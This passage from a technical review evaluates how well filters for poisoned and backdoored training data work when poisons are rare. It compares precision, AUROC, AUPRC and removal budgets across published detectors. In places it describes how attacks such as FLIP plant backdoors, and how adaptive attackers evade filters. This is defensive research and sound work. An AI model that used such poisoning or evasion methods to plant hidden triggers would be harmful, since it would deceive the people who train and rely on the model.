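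| Li's detector, stricter version, film reviews | 33 / 967 | 91% | *0% to 0.31%* | 100% | *23% or more* | *2.8% or more* |
| RFTC, translation | 200 / 9,800 | 98.5% | 0.0% | *97% or more* | *66% or more* | *16% or more* |
| TellTale, CIFAR-10 | 500 / 49,500 | 99.9% | 0.17% | *86%* | *37%* | *5.6%* |

Every filter in the table found at least 90% of the poisoned examples, but at a base rate of 0.01%, most of the examples each one flags would probably be clean. The possible exceptions are the stricter version of Li's detector and RFTC, whose tests were too small or whose results were too coarsely rounded to tell. Small differences in the FPR matter little at a base rate of 10%, but they determine whether a filter would still be useful at 0.1%.

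### Do recall and the FPR stay fixed?

The last two columns assume that a filter keeps its recall and FPR when poisons become rarer. This assumption is reasonable for a filter that scores each example separately and compares the score with a fixed threshold, but much less safe for a filter that compares examples with one another.

GradSentry mostly fits the assumption. Zhao and colleagues varied the base rate from 1% to 90%, and recall stayed at 100%. The average F1 over all datasets and attacks was about 92% at a base rate of 10% and 82% at base rates of 5% and below. If the FPRs from the 10% tests stay fixed, the formula gives an average F1 of 87% at a base rate of 5% and 73% at 1%. The measured 82% lies between these values, so the fall is about what the lower base rate alone would cause.

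The threshold is less certain because it depends on a valley between two peaks, and a few poisons in a large dataset would be unlikely to form a visible second peak. The filter would then fall back on a default threshold of 0.7. On Llama-2-7B, the best thresholds were about 0.76 for FreebaseQA and 0.82 for WebQA, and on some other models they were about 0.80. The lower default may flag more clean examples than the published tests suggest.

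Zhao and colleagues also ran the filters on datasets without any poisons, where the base rate is zero. GradSentry flagged 0.06% of FreebaseQA and 10.6% of WebQA, slightly more than with poisons present. CUBE flagged 33.8% of FreebaseQA, the same as before. GraCeFul always discards its smaller cluster, which contains the poisons when there is an attack. Its recall and F1 on poisoned WebQA imply no false alarms, but without poisons it flagged the clean examples that differed most from the rest, which made up 47.5% of the dataset.

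Chen and colleagues tested the two halves of RFTC separately on 10,000 translation examples. The comparison with a reference model, which uses a fixed threshold, flagged 14.7% to 14.9% of the clean examples at poisoning rates of 1%, 2% and 5%. Clustering alone flagged 0.0% of clean examples at 5% and 2%. At 1%, it flagged 43.8% with the syntactic trigger and about 23% with the other two triggers, which a test at 2% would not have revealed.

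TellTale's FPR rose only slightly as poisons became rarer, from 0.17% at a base rate of 5% to 0.22% at 0.5%. On clean CIFAR-10 it was 1.24%, twice the 0.61% that the abstract gives as the maximum in all evaluations. TellTale uses a clustering method that can leave a clean dataset as a single cluster. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with k-means set to find two clusters, recall on poisoned data was still 97%, but the filter flagged 51% of a clean dataset. ASSET, a rival filter they tested, flagged 1.46% of the clean images in the Narcissus test and 37% of the images in clean CIFAR-10. They argue that every filter should be tested on clean data.

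A dataset with 0.01% poisons is almost identical to a clean one, so the FPR from a test on clean data is probably a better guide than the FPR from a test with 1% or 10% poisons. The next table repeats the calculation with the clean-data FPR and the same recall.

| Filter and test data | FPR with poisons present | FPR without poisons | Precision at 0.1% | Precision at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
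| GradSentry, FreebaseQA | *0.04%* | 0.06% | *63%* | *14%* |
| GraCeFul, WebQA | *0%* | 47.5% | *0.19%* | *0.02%* |
| RFTC, translation | 0.0% | 4.7% | *2.0%* | *0.21%* |
| TellTale, CIFAR-10 | 0.17% | 1.24% | *7.5%* | *0.80%* |

The share of examples flagged by RFTC that are poisoned drops from at least 66% to an estimated 2.0% at a base rate of 0.1%. Nobody has tested the filter at that rate, so the true share may lie between the two figures.

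Density methods, which flag examples that lie far from their neighbours, can behave in the opposite way. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, studied CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. They trained it on 2.3 million image-caption pairs, of which 0.01% to 0.1% were poisoned. Their filter draws a random batch of 1,024 pairs and measures the distance from each image to its 16th nearest neighbour in the model's internal representation. Other versions compare this distance with the same measurement for the image's neighbours.

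The poisons share a trigger, so they form a tight group far from everything else. At a base rate of 0.01%, a batch with one poison has about a 90% chance of containing no other. The poison's nearest neighbours are then all distant clean images, so it stands out. At higher rates more poisons fall into the same batch, and once there are more than 16, at a rate of about 1.7%, the nearest 16 neighbours of a poison can all be poisons. In a controlled experiment, Huang and colleagues found that the distances for poisons fell sharply as the poisoning rate rose, while those for clean images hardly changed. Rarity therefore makes poisons easier for this filter to detect, though Huang and colleagues also report that their density methods still identified poisons consistently at rates of up to 10%, which most attackers would have no reason to reach.

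Even a filter that detects rare poisons well has low precision if the defender flags a fixed share of the data that is much larger than the poisoned share. To test the defence, Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores and trained a new model on the rest. In the test with 0.01% poisons, they deleted about 230,000 pairs to catch at most 230 poisons, so precision could not exceed 0.1%. For the patch trigger, removing 1% was enough to stop the attack, which raises the maximum precision to 1%.

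Li's detector may have the same problem. Its first version flagged 50 of 1,000 examples, which looks like a fixed top 5%. If the cutoff stayed at 5% when the base rate fell to 0.1%, clean examples would replace the missing poisons among those flagged, and precision could not exceed 2%. That is less than half the 5.4% in the first table.

### Sending flagged examples to a second check

Low precision matters less if the defender examines the flagged examples more closely instead of deleting them. In the 10-million example, the filter reduces the search from 10 million examples to 100,000 and misses only 12 of the 250 poisons. Medical screening works similarly, with a cheap first test followed by a more accurate one. Deleting all 100,000 may even be acceptable, depending on how much losing 1% of the data harms the model, which a later section covers.

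Reviewing 100,000 flagged examples by hand at one minute each would take one person about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks. Only about one in every 420 examples would be poisoned. A random sample of 300 flagged examples would contain no poison about half the time, so a reviewer who found none could not conclude that the dataset was clean.

A second automatic filter is cheaper. If its errors are independent of the first filter's, its likelihood ratio multiplies the odds that a flagged example is poisoned. Suppose it catches 90% of the poisons that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of the clean examples. Of the 238 poisons and 100,000 clean examples flagged in the first stage, it would flag 214 poisons and 1,000 clean examples. Precision rises from 0.24% to 18%, but recall over both stages falls to 86%, so 36 poisons remain in the training data instead of 12. For a precision of 50%, the second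 filter would need an FPR of about 0.21%. By the rule of three, showing that its FPR is that low takes about 1,400 clean examples without a false alarm, compared with 126,000 for a single filter with the same precision.

The calculation assumes the two filters are independent, which is hard to achieve in practice. If both react to unusual text, such as garbled translations or answers that don't fit their questions, the second will flag many of the same clean examples as the first. If it wrongly flags 10% of the clean examples that reach it, even though it flags only 1% of ordinary clean data, precision is 2.1%. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first filter, precision doesn't improve.

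There are signs that false alarms share causes. Gao and colleagues found that the trained model misclassified about 59% of the clean images that TellTale had wrongly flagged in two of their tests, and concluded that most of the wrongly flagged images were akin to noise. Huang and colleagues checked the highest-ranked images in their dataset and found placeholders reading "this image is no longer available" with unrelated captions. Any filter that looks for odd examples would probably flag these. The defender should therefore measure the second filter's FPR on clean examples that the first has already flagged, because a test on random clean examples would understate it.

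RFTC's two stages together flagged far fewer clean examples than clustering alone. With the syntactic trigger at a base rate of 1%, the first stage, a comparison with the reference model, flagged all 100 poisons and about 1,455 of the 9,900 clean examples. This raised the share of poisons from 1% in the full set to 6.4% in the examples passed to clustering. Clustering then flagged 99% of the poisons and 0.0% of the clean examples, compared with 43.8% of the clean examples when it ran alone.

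The gain is limited because the first stage improves the odds only about sevenfold. At an original base rate of 0.1%, poisons would make up about 0.7% of the examples that reach the clustering stage, below the 1% at which clustering alone failed. Larger datasets may help the clustering because they contain more poisons at the same rate, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

The second check also has to be able to recognise poisons. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, the researchers mixed 100 poisons with 5,040 clean maths examples and asked a language model to judge each example on criteria such as relevance to the task, safety and privacy. The judge flagged 4.1% of the poisons, and its precision was 1.7%, slightly worse than the 2% that random choice would give. As a second check, it would have cleared about 96% of the poisons that a first filter had found, because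 the attacker had written them as ordinary maths questions and answers. The best of the other filters they tried, an anomaly detector run only on the answers, reached a precision of 37% and a recall of 39%. However, the researchers set its cutoff using the true poisoning rate, which would not be known in practice.

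## Why can a filter with a high AUROC still leave the attack in place?

AUROC, introduced earlier as a comparison of random pairs, can also be written as an average over the poisons. For each poison, take the share of clean examples that score above it, which is the FPR of a threshold placed at that poison's score. Then

AUROC = 1 − the average of these shares.

This formula uses only shares, so AUROC doesn't change when poisons become rarer, as long as the score distributions of poisoned and clean examples stay the same. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example of two groups with the same 100 positive cases and identical score distributions. One has 100 negatives and the other has 1,900. The AUROC is 0.934 in both, but average precision (the AUPRC as defined in the first section) is 0.918 in the balanced group and 0.463 in the other.

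AUROC also averages over the whole ranking, but a defender deletes only the top of it. If a filter deletes the K highest-scoring examples, as in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025), the order of the examples below rank K affects the AUROC but not the new model.

### Two filters on 10 million examples

Suppose 250 of a dataset's 10 million examples are poisoned. Filter A ranks every poisoned example above 99% of the clean ones and below the other 1%. Filter B ranks 90% of the poisoned examples above all the clean ones and scatters the remaining 10% at random through the ranking.

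Under filter A, 1% of the clean examples score above each poison, so the AUROC is 0.99. Under filter B, no clean examples score above 225 of the poisons, and an average of 50% score above each of the other 25. The average over all 250 poisons is 5%, so the AUROC is 0.95. Filter A has the higher AUROC, but a defender using it deletes about 100,000 clean examples before reaching the first poison, whereas filter B removes 225 poisons before deleting any clean examples.

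| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| AUPRC with 250 poisons | 0.001 | 0.90 |
| AUPRC with 500,000 poisons (5%) | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Recall at an FPR of 0.1% | 0% | 90% |
| Recall at an FPR of 2% | 100% | 90.2% |
| Clean examples deleted to remove 225 poisons | about 100,000 | 0 |
| Clean examples deleted to remove all 250 | about 100,000 | about 9.6 million |

A defender who can spare slightly more than 1% of the data removes every poison with filter A, while filter B leaves 25 in place. Those 25 would probably be harmless in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, where even 100 poisoned documents failed, but they could be enough for the adapter backdoors described earlier, one of which needed only 15. Which filter is better depends on how much clean data the defender can lose and how many poisons the attack needs, and AUROC doesn't account for either.

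In the table, filter B has higher recall than filter A below an FPR of 1% and lower recall above it, so their ROC curves cross at that point. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani et al., 2024) repeats an established warning against comparing the areas under curves that cross. When a paper reports only the areas, readers can easily miss that the curves cross.

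### Equal removal budgets, retrained models

The best test of whether detection scores predict if an attack survives filtering uses image data. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, gave several filters the same removal budget and trained a new model on the data each one kept.

The experiment used CIFAR-10 and an attack called FLIP, which changes only the labels, not the images. The attacker first trains networks on a copy of the data with an ordinary image backdoor and records how their parameters change. The attacker then searches for labels on the clean images that would change a new network's parameters in the same way, and changes the 1,500 labels (3% of the training set) for which this search most strongly favours a wrong class. A network trained on these labels responds to the trigger, a faint wave pattern, although no training image contains it.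 When the attack aimed to make the network classify trucks as deer, it did so for 99.7% of trucks with the trigger.

A filter for this attack has to find wrong labels. Four of the filters compare each image with others, using the internal representations of DINOv2, a public image network that learned without labels:

- Neighbour disagreement is the share of an image's 20 nearest neighbours that carry a different label.
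- Neighbour similarity compares how close the image is to neighbours with its own label and to neighbours with the best competing label.
- The class-average score measures how much better the image matches the average image of another class than that of its own.
- The trimmed class-average score recomputes each average after dropping the 20% of the class that lies furthest from it.

The fifth filter was Confident Learning, a published method that finds label errors by comparing the given labels with a classifier's predicted probabilities. Dey and Islam ran it on the same DINOv2 representations.

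The next table covers the attack that makes a model classify dogs as cats. Nearly all the changed labels were on dog images and had been changed to "cat". Each filter deleted 2,728 of the 50,000 images, and each new model was a ResNet-32, a small image network, trained from scratch with the same settings. Without a filter, the attack succeeded 94.7% of the time. The floor is 6.1%, the rate at which a model trained on correct labels mistook triggered dogs for cats.

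| Filter | AUROC | AUPRC | Accuracy on clean images | Residual attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 0.348 | 90.5% | 53.6% |
| Neighbour similarity | 0.971 | 0.424 | 90.7% | 56.9% |
| Class average | 0.951 | 0.673 | 91.7% | 23.0% |
| Trimmed class average | 0.951 | 0.727 | 92.0% | 25.7% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 90.6% | 67.3% |

Confident Learning had a higher AUROC than the trimmed class-average filter (0.959 against 0.951), but its AUPRC was about half as high and it left 2.6 times as much of the attack in place. AUROC was also a poor guide to attack removal across the rest of the table. The two filters with the lowest AUROC left the least of the attack in place, and the filter with the highest left more than half of it working.

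Dey and Islam attribute this to AUROC depending mostly on the many clean images that are easy to rank, while a removal budget covers only the top of the ranking. Their figures allow a more specific explanation. The class-average score is zero for any image that matches its own label best, and 92.3% of all images scored exactly zero. A poison in that group is tied with about 46,000 images, almost all of them clean. Because ties count one half, it lowers the AUROC about as much as a poison placed at random. If such poisons caused the whole gap between 0.951 and 1, they would make up about 9% of all poisons. The class-average filter would then closely resemble filter B, with most poisons near the top and the rest mixed in with the clean images.

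On the truck-to-deer attack, the two class-average filters had the highest AUROC, 0.996, and left the lowest attack success rates, 0.4% for the plain version and 0.2% for the trimmed one. But the size of the gap in AUROC was a poor guide to the difference in attack success. Neighbour disagreement scored 0.986, only 0.01 lower, yet the attack succeeded 8.6% of the time after it was used. After Confident Learning, the attack succeeded 51.3% of the time.

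Dey and Islam tested two more pairs of classes. On cars relabelled as trucks, Confident Learning again had the higher AUROC (0.961 against 0.959), while on cats relabelled as dogs the two methods were almost level (0.969 against 0.970). Confident Learning's AUPRC was far lower on both pairs, at 0.480 against 0.789 for cars and 0.494 against 0.786 for cats. The better filter therefore consistently had the higher AUPRC, but it had the higher AUROC on only two of the four pairs.

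A higher AUPRC did not always mean lower attack success either. Neighbour similarity beat neighbour disagreement on both AUROC and AUPRC for dogs and trucks, but attack success was higher after filtering with it (56.9% against 53.6% for dogs, and 11.4% against 8.6% for trucks). On dogs, trimming the class averages raised AUPRC from 0.673 to 0.727, but attack success also rose, from 23.0% to 25.7%. Chance could explain these differences of about 3 points, since attack success after the trimmed filter had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across three training runs with different random seeds.

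The mismatch is larger between neighbour disagreement and Confident Learning. On dogs, their AUPRCs were almost equal (0.348 and 0.353), but their attack success rates were 14 points apart. On trucks, their AUPRCs were 0.614 and 0.584, but their attack success rates were 8.6% and 51.3%. AUPRC averages precision over the whole range of recall, so two filters with the same AUPRC can catch different numbers of poisons when they remove the same number of examples. They may also catch different poisons, and some poisons may contribute more to the attack than others.

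Tuning a filter on its detection score can go wrong for a similar reason. On the truck data, Dey and Islam varied the number of neighbours and retrained the model 20 times. AUPRC peaked at 200 neighbours, but the attack succeeded slightly less often with 500 (0.3% against 0.7%), and clean accuracy was slightly higher. This evidence is weaker because changing the number of neighbours also changed how many images the filter deleted.

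The scores also come from tests in which the attacker ignores the filter. Dey and Islam let the attacker compute the filter's score for each possible label change and use only the low-scoring ones. When the attacker targeted the class-average filter on the dog data, that filter found 1.4% of the changed labels. Neighbour disagreement, which had a much lower AUPRC against the original attack, found 58.5% of the same labels. Neighbour disagreement is harder to evade because its score is a coarse count. At the same level of stealth, the attacker could place 579 label changes below the class-average threshold but only 5 below the neighbour threshold.

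The study covers one image dataset, one network design, one attack and one poisoning rate of 3%. It draws no conclusions from a second trigger, a small patch, because that trigger worked only 32.4% of the time, against 99.9% in the original FLIP paper. DINOv2 is also unusually well suited to CIFAR-10, since a plain nearest-neighbour rule on its representations classifies 96.3% of the images correctly. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to text, but the reasoning does, because any filter that deletes the top of a ranking can rank examples well on average and still rank them badly at the top.

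AUROC was still useful for spotting a filter that could not work. When Dey and Islam computed neighbour disagreement on the poisoned model's representations instead of DINOv2's, its AUROC on the dog data fell from 0.967 to 0.546, close to chance. With representations from a network trained on the correct labels, the AUROC rose to 0.995. No defender has such a network, but the comparison shows that the failure came from fitting the poisoned labels.

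In other experiments, the choice of examples also mattered when the number deleted was the same. *TraceGuard* (2026) tested filters on three backdoor attacks in image-text data. Deleting the same number of examples at random, or by a different selection rule, did not suppress the attacks to a comparable degree.

The closest evidence from language models concerns resistance to jailbreaks, not planted backdoors. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, after removing between 5% and 40% of its training data with either a gradient-based filter or a language-model judge. It then measured the success rate of GCG, an automated method that searches for text to make a model comply with harmful requests. GCG succeeded 38.0% of the time with no data removed. With 20% removed, it succeeded 30.3% of the time after the gradient filter and 39.0% after the judge. With 10%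 removed, the two filters differed by only 1.3 points, about the size of the standard errors. With 40% removed, both filters did slightly worse than no filtering.

### Is AUPRC the better choice for rare poisons?

Many textbooks and papers recommend AUPRC whenever one class is much rarer than the other. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide, calls AUROC deceptive under severe imbalance because a large number of false positives can still be a small share of all negatives. In the toy example, for instance, filter A's 100,000 false positives are only 1% of the clean data. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, likewise found that a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 0.076 when attacks made up 2% of sessions.

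Richardson and colleagues argue that this advice misreads the two measures. They trace it to Davis and Goadrich, who wrote that ROC curves can give an overly optimistic view of a classifier's performance on imbalanced data but did not test the claim. Richardson and colleagues simulated three classifiers on 10,000 examples, with between one and 99 negatives per positive, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. AUROC stayed the same, while AUPRC changed drastically. They conclude that imbalance doesn't inflate AUROC, because AUROC measures how well the classifier separates the classes, whereas precision also depends on the dataset's base rate.

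The medical statistics paper *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) also finds "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" and explains that AUPRC is usually lower on imbalanced data because it measures something different. This is correct, but a defender must still know which examples a filter will delete first. Filter A's AUROC of 0.99 is accurate, yet its first 100,000 deletions will all be clean examples.

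The most detailed objection to AUPRC comes from McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. They also rewrote AUPRC in the same form as AUROC. With π for the base rate, and with both averages taken over the poisons,

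AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / share of all examples flagged)

AUROC and AUPRC can both be calculated from the false positive rate (FPR) at a threshold set at each poison's score. The main difference is that AUPRC divides each FPR by the share of examples flagged at that threshold. That share is tiny near the top of the ranking, so a false positive there lowers AUPRC far more than one further down, while AUROC gives every false positive the same weight.

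In the toy dataset, moving one poison up one place, past a clean example, raises AUROC by 1 / (250 × 9,999,750), or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, wherever in the ranking this happens. The gain in AUPRC depends on the position. If the highest-ranked poison moves from second place to first, AUPRC rises by 0.002. If it moves from place 100,001 to place 100,000, AUPRC rises by about 4 × 10⁻¹³, which is 5 billion times less. Neither AUROC nor AUPRC weights these swaps correctly for a defender who deletes a fixed number of examples, because a swap changes the filtered dataset only if it moves a poison across the cutoff.

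McDermott and colleagues therefore base the choice between AUROC and AUPRC on how harmful each kind of error is, not on class imbalance. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse than misses, as when a laboratory picks a few molecules for expensive tests. They recommend AUROC when the relative harm is unknown. They also recommend it when misses are very harmful, as in cancer screening, because the threshold will then be low and the important errors will be far down the ranking.

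AUROC counts improvements in ranking below the removal cutoff, but these don't help a defender who can remove only 1% or 5% of the data. The argument for AUROC in cancer screening depends on a threshold low enough to catch nearly every case. A surviving backdoor may likewise do far more harm than the loss of some clean text, but the defender can't lower the threshold that far. AUPRC is a closer match when the removal budget is near the number of poisons. In the dog test, the budget was 1.8 times the number of poisons, and AUPRC separated the class-average filters from the others. In the toy dataset, a 1% budget is 400 times the number of poisons, and filter A's AUPRC is near zero even though deleting just over 1% of the data with it would remove the whole attack.

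McDermott and colleagues also prove that if one group has a much smaller share of positives than another, and its scores are accurate probabilities, the single correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly be in the group with the larger share. A defender who pools several data sources and tunes a filter on AUPRC may therefore improve it mainly on the most heavily poisoned source. Most suspicion scores aren't accurate probabilities, as the proof requires, so this is a risk to check for rather than an established flaw of such filters.

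*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software for spotting early cancer in the oesophagus, accepts that neither measure is best in all cases and adds that neither alone shows the practical burden of false positives. A defender likewise needs a figure tied to the number of examples deleted.

### Measures tied to the cutoff

Recall at a fixed low FPR is the most direct replacement for AUROC. Like AUROC, it doesn't depend on the base rate, but it describes a threshold the defender might use. At an FPR of 0.1%, filter B has a recall of 90% and the other toy filter has a recall of 0%. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026) recommends the equivalent for face and fingerprint recognition, where systems accept very few false matches, so most of the ROC curve is never used. It keeps the full AUROC as supplementary context and notes that papers often report error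 rates at strict thresholds without an uncertainty interval, so readers can't tell whether small differences are meaningful.

Richardson and colleagues prefer a partial AUROC, the area under the curve up to a chosen FPR. It averages over several plausible thresholds and still doesn't vary with the base rate. The comparison between filters depends on that limit, however. With the 10% limit they used in their simulations, filter A's average recall would be 90.0% and filter B's 90.5%. With a limit of 0.1%, the averages would be 0% and 90%.

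Recall at a fixed removal budget fixes the amount of data removed, which the defender controls. When poisons are rare, it is nearly the same as recall at a fixed FPR, since almost everything deleted is clean. The defender must be able to choose the budget without information that no real defender has, such as the exact number of poisons. Dey and Islam also computed precision with a cutoff at that number, but only to compare with earlier papers.

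A filter can also miss most of the poison if its deletion budget is divided badly between classes. SPECTRE, a published filter that looks for outliers in a poisoned model's representations, scores each class separately, so its scores are not comparable between classes. Dey and Islam first gave it one budget of 2,728 deletions for the whole dog dataset. Of these, 2,372 fell outside the class that held 1,499 of the 1,500 poisons, and recall was 23.3%. Using the same budget only inside that class gave a recall of 80.5%. A defender wouldn't know which class to choose, so the 80.5% isn't achievable in practice, but the 23.3% reflects how the researchers applied the filter more than how well it ranks images within a class.

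Tied scores can also make recall at a small deletion budget arbitrary. Neighbour disagreement with 20 neighbours can take only 21 values, and 156 images in the dog data had the maximum score. Dey and Islam's code broke ties by dataset order, so if a defender deleted only 100 images, that order would decide which of the 156 remained.

AUPRC is more useful when the evaluator recalculates it for the base rate the defender expects. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, Fréry and colleagues, 2019) does this by, in effect, using the previous section's precision formula with the expected base rate π₀ at every step of the AUPRC sum. In the paper's test on credit-card transactions, 0.17% of them fraudulent, this gave very nearly the same values as repeatedly discarding examples at random to reach the target rate.

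They advise choosing π₀ to fit the purpose. To anticipate how a system will perform in use, they suggest the lowest rate the user expects, which gives the worst case. The choice can change which model ranks first. They compared how different metrics ranked 30 models on each of 614 classification problems. On the four problems where positives made up less than 1% of the data, rankings by average precision recalculated for a 50% rate agreed more with AUROC rankings than with ordinary AUPRC rankings. An unrealistic rate can also hide a large difference between filters, as the toy example shows. At a 50% rate, the recalculated average precision would be 0.95 for filter A and 0.97 for filter B, while at the true rate of 0.0025% it is 0.001 and 0.90.

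The recalculation assumes that the filter's scores would not change at the new base rate, which the previous section showed to be unsafe for filters that cluster the data. Chance can also strongly affect the result when the test set is small. If a filter ranks every poison above all 5,000 clean test examples, its recalculated average precision is 1 at any base rate. If a single clean example scores above all the poisons, it represents 2,000 clean examples in the 10-million-example dataset, and the recalculated average precision at 250 poisons falls to about 0.06.

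## How much clean data does a filter discard when nobody knows how many poisons there are?

To turn a ranking into a filter, the defender must decide how far down the ranking to delete. Published filters set this cutoff in four main ways.

| Cutoff rule | Example | What the defender has to know | Effect on a dataset without poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A multiple of the number of poisons | The spectral filter of Tran and colleagues | An upper bound on that number | Deletes the whole budget, unless the bound is zero |
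| A fixed share of each class | SPECTRE, as Dey and Islam ran it | Nothing, but the right share depends on the attack | Deletes that share |
| A fixed score | Neighbour disagreement above 0.5 | Nothing | Deletes any clean data that scores higher |
| A cutoff inferred from the data | GradSentry, TraceGuard | Nothing | Varies, and some of these filters always delete something |

The spectral filter deletes 1.5 times the assumed number of poisons under each label. The original SPECTRE also bases its cutoff on the number of poisons. A fixed cutoff works only if a score means the same thing in every dataset. Neighbour disagreement nearly meets this condition, since a score above 0.5 always means that most of an image's nearest neighbours carry a different label.

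Some rules filter each label separately, so they need labeled data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the spectral filter to models of computer code and still processes the training set one label at a time. Instructions and answers for a language model usually have no such labels, so the defender has to group them some other way, for example by source, or treat the whole dataset as one class.

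### Budgets based on the number of poisons

Suppose a dataset contains m poisons, the filter deletes c × m examples, and its recall is r. Then

clean examples deleted = (c − r) × m

precision = r / c

Neither formula depends on the size of the dataset. With c = 1.5 and a recall of 90%, precision is 60% whether poisons make up 5% of the data or 0.0025%. Recall would probably fall as poisons became rarer, because more clean outliers could take up the few deletions allowed, but the loss of clean data would stay small. In the earlier example of 250 poisons among 10 million examples, the budget is 375 deletions, so even a filter that picked them at random would have an FPR of only about 0.004%. A defender who didn't know the number of poisons might allow for 1% and delete 150,000 examples, at least 149,750 of them clean.

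Applying the rule to every label multiplies the loss of clean data. If 500 poisons in CIFAR-10 all carry one label, removing 750 images from each of the ten labels deletes 7,500, at least 7,000 of them clean. Researchers who know the attacked class can filter only that class and delete 750 images, as few as 250 of them clean.

Some published tests run a filter only on the attacked class. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the researchers ran the spectral filter this way, and it flagged 135 images in a search for 100 poisons. They acknowledge that a real defender wouldn't know the class. Even with this help, the filter found no poisons for most of the class pairs they tested. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) also restricted SPECTRE, which normally examines every class, to the target class. Both papers present attacks, so giving the defence extra help makes their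 claims of evasion more convincing. In a paper that recommends a filter, the same setting would make the filter look better than it is.

Dey and Islam measured how much SPECTRE depends on knowing the target class. On the data with dogs relabelled as cats, SPECTRE caught 82.8% of the poisons and discarded 1,739 clean images when they specified which class to search. Without that information, it had to delete half of every class to catch 84.9%, which works out at about 23,700 clean images, almost 14 times as many.

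A filter's settings can also rely on oracle information. Dey and Islam tried several ways to choose the number of neighbours for neighbour disagreement without using the poison labels. On the dog data, none was best at every removal budget, and they acknowledge that their results for that filter include a tuning advantage a real defender would not have.

### Clean images deleted at equal recall

An evaluation can avoid choosing a budget by fixing the recall and counting the clean images lost. Dey and Islam did this for the label-changing attack of the previous section, which altered 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels. They counted how many clean images each filter deletes to catch 90% of the changed labels.

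SPECTRE, the spectral filter and activation clustering search the representations of a model trained on the poisoned labels and delete the same share of every class. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups and treats the smaller one as suspect. A fourth filter uses that model's loss, assuming that the model fits wrong labels less well than correct ones. The last, the trimmed class-average filter, uses DINOv2's representations instead and is a version of what Dey and Islam call a prototype audit.

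| Filter | Trucks as deer: poisons caught | Trucks as deer: clean images deleted | Dogs as cats: poisons caught | Dogs as cats: clean images deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed class average | 1,350 | 69 | 1,350 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE | 1,445 | 8,555 | 1,274 (below 90%) | about 23,700 |
| Activation clustering | 1,370 | 8,630 | 1,384 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 1,355 | 11,145 | 1,146 (below 90%) | about 23,900 |
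| Model's loss | about 1,350 | 14,382 | about 1,350 | 29,393 |

SPECTRE and the spectral filter never reached 90% on the dog data, so the table gives their results after deleting half of every class.

On the truck data, the cutoff rule explains most of the clean images lost by the three class-share filters, although Dey and Islam attribute the filters' high losses to the representations they search. Deleting 20% of every class removes 10,000 images. Only 1,500 were poisons, so each filter had to delete at least 8,500 clean images however well it ranked them, and SPECTRE deleted 8,555.

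The comparison is slightly unfair to SPECTRE, because its 10,000 deletions caught 96% of the poisons, not 90%, but deleting a smaller share of each class wouldn't have changed much. About a fifth of the images labelled "deer" were poisons (1,209 images). To reach 90% recall overall, SPECTRE would have to delete at least 17% of the images labelled "deer", even with a perfect ranking. Its rule deletes the same share of the other nine classes, so it would lose more than 7,000 clean images in total. The class-average filter avoids this because its scores are comparable between classes, so a single cutoff can cover the whole dataset.

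On the dog data, the ranking is also part of the problem. Poisons made up about 23% of the images labelled as cats, but SPECTRE missed 15% of all the poisons even after deleting half of each class.

SPECTRE rescales each class's representations separately, so a clean image in one class can outscore a poison in another. Its recall was therefore 23.3% when 2,728 images were deleted under a global cutoff, and 80.5% when the same number were deleted from the attacked class alone. The global cutoff deleted only 356 images labelled as cats, the attacked class, but about 350 of them were poisons, so the highest-scoring images in that class were almost all poisons.

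Spreading the 2,728 deletions evenly over the dataset wouldn't have solved the problem. It would have removed about 5.5% of each class, or 355 of the images labelled as cats, so recall could have been at most 24%.

The 90% point in the table also relies on oracle information, because Dey and Islam used the true poison labels to place each filter's cutoff there. They argue that this is the right way to compare filters at equal protection, but say that a defender could not choose this setting. The threshold a defender could set caught 91.3% of the poisons on the truck data and 67.7% on the dog data. The count of 69 clean images is also optimistic. When they trained new models on the filtered truck data, the same class-average filter deleted 2,981 images, at least 1,481 of them clean.

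### Verified examples in place of a budget

A defender who has already identified a few poisons can look for others like them. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, built an image filter on this idea. It starts from a small set of examples that an expert has inspected and marked as clean or poisoned. For CIFAR-10, the default set has 22 images, with two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisons. A network trained on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, supplies the representations. The score of every other image is a weighted average of the marks:

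score = Σ wⱼgⱼ / Σ wⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(τ × similarity to verified image j)

Here gⱼ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image, and τ controls how strongly the closest images dominate. The filter deletes an image if its score is at least 0.5, which requires the two poisons to have at least as much total weight as the 20 clean images.

Han and colleagues tested the filter on attacks that use 500 correctly labeled poisoned images to make a model misclassify one chosen test image. In feature collision and bullseye polytope, the attacker makes the poisons' features resemble those of the test image in a network that the defender will fine-tune. In gradient matching, the defender trains a model from scratch, and the poisons push its parameters in the direction the attacker wants.

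They compared SAGE with three other methods:

- Deep k-NN deletes an image if the most common label among its neighbours differs from its own.
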